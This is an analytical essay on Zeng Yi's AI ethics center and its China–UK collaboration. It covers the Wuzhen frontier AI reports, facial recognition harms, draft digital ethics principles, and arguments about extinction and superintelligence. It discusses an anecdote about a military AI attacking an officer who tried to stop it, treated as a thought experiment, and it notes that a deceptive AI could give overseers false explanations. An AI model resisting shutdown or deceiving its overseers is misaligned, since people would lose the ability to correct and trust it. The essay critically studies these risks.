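Supporters can point out that few institutions keep Chinese and Western researchers writing together about dangerous AI. Zeng and his Cambridge colleagues have done so since 2019, through a pandemic and a trade conflict over chips. The November report, whose contributors are mostly Chinese, cites Western safety work, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Shared references make later negotiations easier because each side at least knows what the other means by "loss of control".

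The program also moved closer to the most serious risks with its third report, which covers frontier AI, the most capable systems. More than 50 experts discussed the outline in March 2026. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), they included people from the OECD, UNESCO, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was still co-leading the program. Zeng presented the finished report at Wuzhen in November. According to People's Daily's *开源开放 共建共享* (2026), the report maps the risks of frontier AI, reviews how governments and others manage them, and identifies the main gaps. The conference plans to make the series annual.

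Statements by the summit's host give some support to the other reading. Premier Li Qiang opened the 2026 summit by calling for "a community with a shared future in cyberspace", according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The summit also included a meeting for ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026). Tao and Yin (2026), in *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit*, quote Li's opposition to a "digital iron curtain". The November 2025 report had made much the same complaint a year earlier, criticizing "technological blockades" and governance by "small cliques".

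That report treats China and the United States differently. It recommends China's rules for labeling AI-generated content as a reference for other countries and doesn't criticize any Chinese policy. It credits the United States for its risk framework and its part in the network of safety institutes, but its passages on geopolitics are directed mainly at policies associated with Washington. Having a foreign co-leader makes this difference in treatment look more neutral than it would in a ministry's own document.

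Some of the criticism of export controls could still be right, and many Western economists would agree with parts of it. The report's lack of criticism of China is stronger evidence of diplomatic influence, because independent researchers from several countries would probably have found something to criticize there, such as state surveillance or the lack of a national AI law.

Both readings of the report can be true. Chinese officials gain a respectable platform for their views, and researchers get to discuss loss of control with people from Huawei and Alibaba. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the other foreign contributors may well be willing to accept some official slogans in exchange for that access. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much of the text they can change, which readers can't tell from the published version alone. The conference could help by releasing an early draft alongside the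 final version, with the comments that led to each change.

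## Position papers on present-day harms and catastrophic risk

Zeng is the sole author of most of the essays on the center's website, so his reasoning is easier to follow there than in the conference reports, which had dozens of contributors. He wants researchers to work on present-day harms and catastrophic risk at the same time, but he has much better evidence about the harms. His team's work on facial recognition draws on measured error rates and real data leaks, while his essays on extinction rely mostly on general reasoning and a comparison with ants.

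### Facial recognition and privacy

The team's most detailed study of a present-day harm is *Responsible Facial Recognition and Beyond* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2019). It probably predates the center, since its listed affiliations include the Institute of Automation but not the center. Zeng, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that facial recognition has benefits, such as finding missing children, and discuss five concerns: privacy, security, accuracy, bias and freedom.

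The main Chinese example on privacy is SenseNets, a company in Shenzhen. In February 2019, security experts found that it had left more than 2.5 million records in an unprotected database. Such leaks do lasting damage because people cannot change their faces as they would a stolen password.

On accuracy, they cite British police trials in which 2,297 of 2,470 matches were wrong in South Wales and 34 of 42 were wrong in London. These are shares of the alerts, not of all the faces scanned, and even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alerts when it looks for very few people. Suppose a camera scans 100,000 faces, including those of ten wanted people, and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It will flag about 100 innocent people and at most ten wanted ones, so roughly nine alerts in ten will be false. This supports the team's condition that a human should make the final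 decision.

Their evidence on bias includes a test in which Amazon's software compared photos of the 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photos and produced 28 false matches. People of color made up 20% of the members but 39% of the false matches, so the software falsely matched about 10% of the members of color and 4% of the others.

Switching from faces to another body feature wouldn't solve these problems. In the studies that Zeng and colleagues cite, software identified people's gender from their gait with over 95% accuracy, and a fingerprint system recognized 92% of men but 85% of women.

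They ask developers to do six things:

- make recognition more accurate and robust in real conditions;
- protect stored data with access controls and audits;
- reduce differences in accuracy between groups;
- get informed consent and let people withdraw their data;
- train models in ways that don't expose private information, for example on encrypted data;
- assess risks throughout the life of a product, with help from outside organizations.

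Withdrawing data is the hardest of these technically. Deleting a photograph from a database is easy, but a trained model still contains what it learned from the photograph, and retraining it can be expensive.

The team asks much less of governments. They describe San Francisco's ban on city use of facial recognition and Sweden's fine against a school that used it to track the attendance of 22 students, but they don't recommend either measure for China.

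Zeng and colleagues are firmest in opposing the monitoring of students in classrooms. A product demonstration by the Chinese company Megvii had shown software that tracked how often students raised their hands or leaned over the table. The researchers object that points on a face don't reveal what a person feels, that teachers would watch statistics instead of students, and that students would learn to act for the camera. They apply Confucius's rule against doing to others what you wouldn't want done to yourself, and conclude that schools shouldn't use the technology. In slides from 2020, Zeng imagines a student who has spent 18 years under such a system being told that AI would make a good career.

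The same rule could apply outside schools, since many adults wouldn't want street cameras to identify them everywhere they go. Others would accept the cameras for their own safety, so the rule doesn't settle whether to use them. The paper lists tracking criminals among the benefits of facial recognition and asks only for a balance between public safety and privacy, without explaining where that balance lies.

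In March 2020, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the China-UK centre and a college at Tsinghua University asked people for their views on facial recognition in daily life and in health emergencies. Like the center's own surveys, their *Facial Recognition and Public Health Management Survey* (2020) was opt-in. According to Zeng, the 1,137 participants still cared about privacy during the pandemic, but were more willing to allow access to their facial data when there was a serious security concern.

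Zeng also notes in his slides that very few AI applications announce an end date before they start. In *Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences*, a Future of Life Institute interview about the pandemic, he accepts that some health surveillance could stay in place to help with future outbreaks, but not so much that it damages privacy, human agency or human rights. Setting an end date in advance would help, because officials would have to justify keeping a system running past it.

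### Bias, disinformation and the draft principles

Zeng's more recent concern about bias is cultural. In a November 2025 lecture, summarized in Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi*, he said that 90% of the content behind language models is in English, so models like ChatGPT can't represent local values. He wants every country to be able to build its own datasets and data centers, with support through the United Nations, and to store its data at home. Better datasets in more languages would probably help, but where a country stores the data doesn't affect what a model learns from it.

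None of the team's examples of bias concerns ethnic minorities in China. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher quoted in AI Now Institute's *Smile for the camera*, worries that companies will build Chinese ideas about race into emotion recognition and export them. She also warns that sensitive personal data is especially dangerous when the state holds it.

The center's broadest text on present-day harms is its *Ethical Principles and Guidelines for Digital Technology* (2023), a draft that it led with the Center for Long-term AI. It covers much more than AI, including virtual reality and cloud computing. Under the draft, developers and service providers should:

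- tell people how they will use personal information, and get consent first;
- let people revoke permission to generate content from their biometric data;
- assess in advance how a service could affect children, older people, disabled people and ethnic minorities;
- label generated content and never hide that a service isn't human;
- offer an alternative to anyone who refuses the service.

The draft calls for faster lawmaking on new technologies and prompt action against illegal or unethical uses. It also recommends that governments work with schools and companies to retrain people who lose their jobs.

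The draft's consent rule would be hard to follow literally because it has no exceptions, so a hospital couldn't look up an unconscious patient's records. The draft also calls for measures against technology that spreads "negative values and speech" or disrupts the existing social order. It defines neither, so a government could use those words against fraud or against its critics. In July 2026, almost three years after the text came out, the center still listed it as a draft for comments.

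Zeng often discusses disinformation, though no post on the center's site deals mainly with it. In the center's *Weaving a global network of AI governance* (2023), he writes that AI-made disinformation has done great damage to trust and even threatens global politics, but he gives no figures or cases. Under the draft principles, developers should label generated content, which helps with careless or commercial uses but not with a propagandist who leaves the label off. Zeng asks governments to use AI to detect disinformation and misunderstandings between countries, and not to produce falsehoods for military or political ends.

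### From present-day AI to extinction

The center's *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023) first appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, under Zeng's name. He defends the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, both of which he had signed. The argument runs as follows:

1. Pandemics, nuclear war and AI are alike in that they are hard to predict, affect everyone and can kill on a very large scale.
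2. In the long term, a superintelligence might view humans as ants and compete with them for resources.
3. In the short term, AI doesn't understand life or death, so it could threaten human survival by mistake, and people might not notice in time.
4. Present-day AI could also inflame hatred between people, control lethal weapons or serve people with bad intentions.
5. Researchers might be able to deal with the long-term danger if they start now, but the short-term one is more urgent.

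Zeng concludes that developers should release safety solutions and put AI through extreme stress tests. He also wants a Global AI Safety Committee with members from every country.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war shows how serious an AI catastrophe could be, but not how likely it is. Researchers can study past pandemics, but they have no data on past AI catastrophes.

The claim that AI could end humanity by mistake is the weakest part of the argument. A lack of understanding may well explain a system's strange errors, but an error can only kill on that scale if the system controls something extremely dangerous and nobody can stop it. A chatbot that invents a court case meets neither condition. An automated system for launching nuclear weapons could meet both, so the argument works much better for weapons than for AI in general. The argument also doesn't depend on whether AI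 understands death, because a system that understood it perfectly could be just as dangerous.

Zeng made the case about weapons to the UN Security Council on 18 July 2023. The official record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), lists him as a briefer alongside Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The text is on the center's site as *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023).

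Zeng starts from the premise that current AI only processes information and doesn't truly understand it. He thinks it therefore can't be a responsible agent, and that humans shouldn't let it conduct negotiations between countries or decide to kill anyone. He also thinks human control of weapons has to be "sufficient, effective and responsible", and gives cognitive overload as an example of how it can fall short. An officer who has to approve a target every few seconds is formally in charge but can't check anything.

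On extinction, he argued that in the short term people have no protection against AI that exploits their weaknesses, and that in the long term humans haven't given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, which may take decades. He asked the Council to consider a working group on both problems, and said humans should always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons.

The proposal on nuclear weapons is convincing even without the premises about extinction, since the risk of a false alarm is enough to justify it. The long-term argument is incomplete, because a superintelligence with no reason to protect humans wouldn't necessarily have a reason to harm them. It would also need a goal that conflicts with human survival, such as taking over land or energy that people need.

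By 2025 Zeng was telling students about a supposedly real case. According to Yenching Academy, he said that a military AI ordered to eliminate targets at all costs had tried to attack an officer who wanted to stop it. He gave no place or date. The account closely resembles a story that a US Air Force colonel told in 2023 and later corrected, saying it was a thought experiment. Without details of a separate event, Zeng's account is best treated as a hypothetical example of a badly specified goal.

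### A safety process that outlasts governments

In *The AI Safety Process*, Zeng (2025) argues that AI safety needs a lasting process that no country or organization owns and that intergovernmental bodies coordinate, because a change of government can interrupt the current work. Academics and companies began organized work on AI safety at least as early as a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, and governments now lead it through summits and safety institutes.

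Zeng's worry about changes of government proved justified two weeks after the essay's date of 6 January 2025, when President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. But intergovernmental bodies also depend on governments for money and permission to act, so moving the work to them would only reduce the problem. He doesn't explain who would pay for the process or how its members would settle disagreements.

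He also describes safety as only one part of AI governance, which has to support development and use as well. He cites the extinction statement in a reference but doesn't otherwise mention extinction or name any specific danger. His position here is milder than in 2023.

### Principles for living with superintelligence

*Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023) is the center's most speculative text. The Center for Long-term AI wrote it, with Zeng, Lu and Sun as the main drafters. Zeng writes in *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* that they also published it in the journal *AI and Ethics*.

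The drafters assume that humans will very likely be able to create intelligent life that equals or surpasses them. They define today's AI as lifeless but treat artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as alive. They reason that because a superintelligence would surpass humans in every cognitive ability, it would probably surpass them in empathy and altruism too. They also expect humans who can't live in harmony with existing species to have more trouble living with new ones. They conclude that there is reason for confidence if people find their proper place among other forms of life.

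Their inference from intelligence to altruism isn't sound. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at empathy in the sense of working out what another person feels, but it could have that ability without being motivated to care about the person, as a skilled con artist does.

The text contains 22 principles, with 11 for advanced AI, six for humans and five for both. Several extend familiar rules about present-day harms to the future. For example, a superintelligence shouldn't use people's private information without consent or hold biased views of them. Humans should also respect an AI's privacy as long as it poses no actual challenge to human safety.

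That exception could be dangerously narrow. To find out whether an AI is planning something harmful, its overseers might need to examine its memory or reasoning. Under the principle, they would apparently need evidence of danger before they could do so. An AI has a duty to explain itself when humans are affected, but a deceptive one would give a false explanation.

The rules on survival have a similar problem. Under these rules, humans shouldn't threaten the survival of groups of advanced AI for human benefit unless the risk to human existence is extreme. Read literally, this would protect a group of AI systems that had ruined a country's economy, since humanity as a whole would survive. The rules also allow courts to decide against keeping an AI alive if it breaks the law, but this would help only if the AI accepted the verdict.

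The digital technology draft, which came out nine months later, requires meaningful human control "at all times and under any circumstances". The two texts are compatible if that rule covers only present-day tools. Neither explains when one set of rules should give way to the other.

### The comparison with ants

The 2023 essay mentions ants in a single clause, and Zeng developed the comparison in his 2025 lecture. He said that chatbots asked about ants and humans usually list uses for ants, such as medicine, animal feed or an ingredient in jam. He took this as a sign that people divide the world into users and things to use. According to Yenching Academy, he then asked whether people who fear superintelligence had ever thought of protecting ants, and argued that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants.

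People rarely hate ants, but they destroy nests when they build houses. The comparison supports only the conclusion that a superintelligence could harm humans without malice if its goal conflicted with their needs and nothing restrained it.

It doesn't show that a superintelligence would have such a goal. A large gap in intelligence gives the stronger side power, but doesn't determine how it uses that power. Humans are much more intelligent than dogs, and many people treat their dogs as family. Ants also had no part in designing humans and can't negotiate with them, whereas people will build the first superintelligence, if anyone does, and can try to influence its goals. Zeng himself relies on this difference when he proposes developing empathy in AI.

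The gorilla example that he and his colleagues borrowed from Nick Bostrom is better. Many people like gorillas, but humans have still destroyed much of their habitat, so goodwill may not be enough if the stronger side wants something else more.

Zeng also seems to conclude that humans should treat weaker creatures well if they hope to be treated well themselves. This could work if AI learns from human behavior, and the chatbot's list of uses is some evidence that it does. But a model that copied human attitudes directly would learn to treat ants badly. It would treat humans badly only if it learned the more general rule that the strong may use the weak, and Zeng's example doesn't test whether models learn that.

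The ant analogy also counts against the symbiosis principles. Humans have far more capacity for empathy than ants do, but they still step on ants. If greater intelligence reliably brought altruism towards weaker beings, ants would have little to fear from people. It is hard to see how Zeng can both use the analogy as a warning and expect superintelligence to be kind because it is intelligent.

### Existential risk as a cultural story

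In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025) argues that AI ethics converges across cultures. Younas also questions the picture of AI as a dangerous new species, describing it as a mainly Western story.

Younas points to traditions in which powerful beings appear without ending the world. In Islamic accounts of the end times, figures such as the Mahdi and the Dajjal belong to a divine plan. Confucian thinkers place power within harmonious relationships, and many Indigenous American and African traditions treat powerful spirits as part of a web of mutual duties. Younas adds that even the dinosaurs came and went without a "moral apocalypse". Younas concludes that people should resist "the totalizing narrative of existential dread" and treat AI as an "other" with whom they can have an ethical relationship, without dismissing legitimate risks.

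These traditions may help people decide how to respond to advanced AI, but they are not evidence about what such a system would do, which depends on its goals, its abilities and the controls on it. Two of the examples also support the opposite conclusion. The Dajjal is a great deceiver in Islamic tradition, and the dinosaurs were dominant animals that died out, which is what some people fear could happen to humans.

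Younas makes a better point about assumptions, since officials who think of AI only as an enemy may neglect cooperation. But existential risk isn't just a Western concern, as Zeng's own essays show.

### Counting the center's output by concern

A count of the center's publications gives a rough idea of how it divides its attention. The count covers 30 posts on the center's site, from April 2019 to January 2025, and four reports that list it as an issuing body: STREAM, the AGILE Index 2024, the AGILE Index 2025 and the *Global Index for AI Safety*.

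Each item gets one code, based on its main subject:

- **Present-day harms:** damage that existing technology does, such as loss of privacy.
- **Catastrophic risk:** strong AI, human extinction or AI in war.
- **Environment:** using AI to protect the climate or wildlife.
- **General:** everything else, including texts that give similar weight to present and future risks.

Undated posts take their year from the dated posts on either side of them, so one or two could belong to a neighboring year.

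| Year | Present-day harms | Catastrophic risk | General | Environment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2020–2021 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 2022 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| 2023 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **3** | **7** | **21** | **3** | **34** |

The three items on present-day harms are the facial recognition survey, a paper on the risks of virtual worlds and the digital technology draft. Seven items address catastrophic risk, but two of them are the center's posts on military AI, which armies already use. Counting those two as present-day harms would give each category five items.

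The other five all date from 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement. The center seems to have been responding to events, and the count shows no steady shift towards distant risks. Throughout, the center has written most often about governance in general.

The center's front page looks more weighted toward catastrophic risk. In July 2026 it showed ten posts, of which five count as catastrophic risk, four as general and one, the digital technology draft, as present-day harms. None has "privacy" or "bias" in its title. But the newest post was 18 months old, so the page is a poor guide to what the center was doing in 2026.

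The method also gives every text equal weight, so an essay of a few paragraphs counts as much as an index of 40 countries. Several posts only introduce texts by others, such as UNESCO, the World Health Organization and the Chinese government. Each text gets only one code, so some of its subjects aren't counted. The digital technology draft deals with privacy, discrimination and false content but counts once, and the privacy clauses in the symbiosis principles don't count at all.

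The count leaves out some of the most relevant work. On present-day harms, it omits the 2019 paper on facial recognition and the tool for assessing AI systems. It also omits two items listed by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh in *Translation Series on AI Ethics, Governance and Sustainable Development*: the full report on facial recognition and public health, and a translation of World Health Organization guidance on contact tracing and privacy. On catastrophic risk, it omits the sister bodies' research on superintelligence. A count of everything Zeng's group has produced could give quite a different result.

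### Why the center works on both

Zeng's main reason is that governments and companies react too late. In a September 2024 speech, he complained that they mostly deal with risks they already know about, and he called for international cooperation to address current risks and plan ahead for catastrophic or existential ones. If it takes decades to give a superintelligence a reason to protect people, researchers need to start before one exists.

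Zeng also thinks the two kinds of risk can have the same cause. His slides from 2020 describe Chinese food delivery apps whose software kept shortening delivery times. Riders who couldn't keep up lost money, so some broke traffic rules and risked their lives. Zeng pointed out that the software had no understanding of what speeding up meant for the riders. He then quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

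This is a much better example than the ants because it really happened. The companies wanted fast deliveries, and the software optimized for speed in ways that harmed riders. A far more capable system with a badly chosen goal could do far more damage. The example is limited because managers could change the delivery times once the public complained, while the fear about superintelligence is that nobody could correct it.

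### The dispute over priorities

Some researchers think that talk of distant risks draws attention away from people AI already harms. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, raised this objection to the pause letter in 2023. In their view, the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and left out what AI companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data.

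Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Zeng's partner at Cambridge, argued in 2019 that concerns about present-day harms and catastrophic risk are closely connected and that researchers shouldn't split into rival camps. For example, methods that protect privacy by removing a person's photograph from a trained model could also help developers remove instructions for making a weapon. But not all work applies to both. Labeling fake videos does nothing to control a superintelligence, and researchers have limited time to divide between the two subjects.

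The center's record only weakly supports Gebru and Bender's objection that attention to catastrophe distracts from present-day harms. It produced one item on present-day harms in 2023, when its interest in catastrophe peaked, and none in 2024 or 2025, when that interest had fallen. Its biggest omission is government surveillance, which probably has more to do with politics than with an interest in superintelligence. Tsinghua CISS, a security think tank in Beijing, describes AI risk as "constructed", meaning that negotiators promote the dangers that suit their agendas. By that account, Chinese researchers may find it safer to write about human extinction than about police surveillance.

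Other researchers have the opposite worry, that a broad ethics agenda leaves too little effort for preventing catastrophe. Bostrom made the general argument in a 2013 paper on existential risk, though he wasn't writing about AI ethics in particular. He warned against spreading scarce altruism over many pleasant but less effective projects. On a conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would be worth:

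10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

That is 100 million lives, far more than any privacy rule could save. Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development* ranks the risks in a similar but less extreme way. It treats privacy leaks and disinformation as problems that developers can manage through repeated testing and upgrades, and calls aligning superintelligence the "real challenge".

Bostrom's calculation is only useful if someone can tell which projects reduce the risk by one millionth of a percentage point. Nobody can measure a change that small, so nobody can know whether an essay about a Global AI Safety Committee achieves it or achieves nothing. People can, however, check the effect of a rule that keeps emotion recognition out of schools. The article also understates the risk to privacy, because an upgrade can't undo a leak of facial data.

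Bostrom's worry applies to some of the center's work. In the safety index, the pillar on existential safety barely affects a country's rank, and by 2025 Zeng was writing about AI safety without naming any catastrophe. A broad agenda may still be worthwhile if it gets officials who came to discuss privacy or development to listen to concerns about catastrophic risk. The best example is the Security Council briefing, where Zeng raised extinction along with disinformation and the control of weapons.
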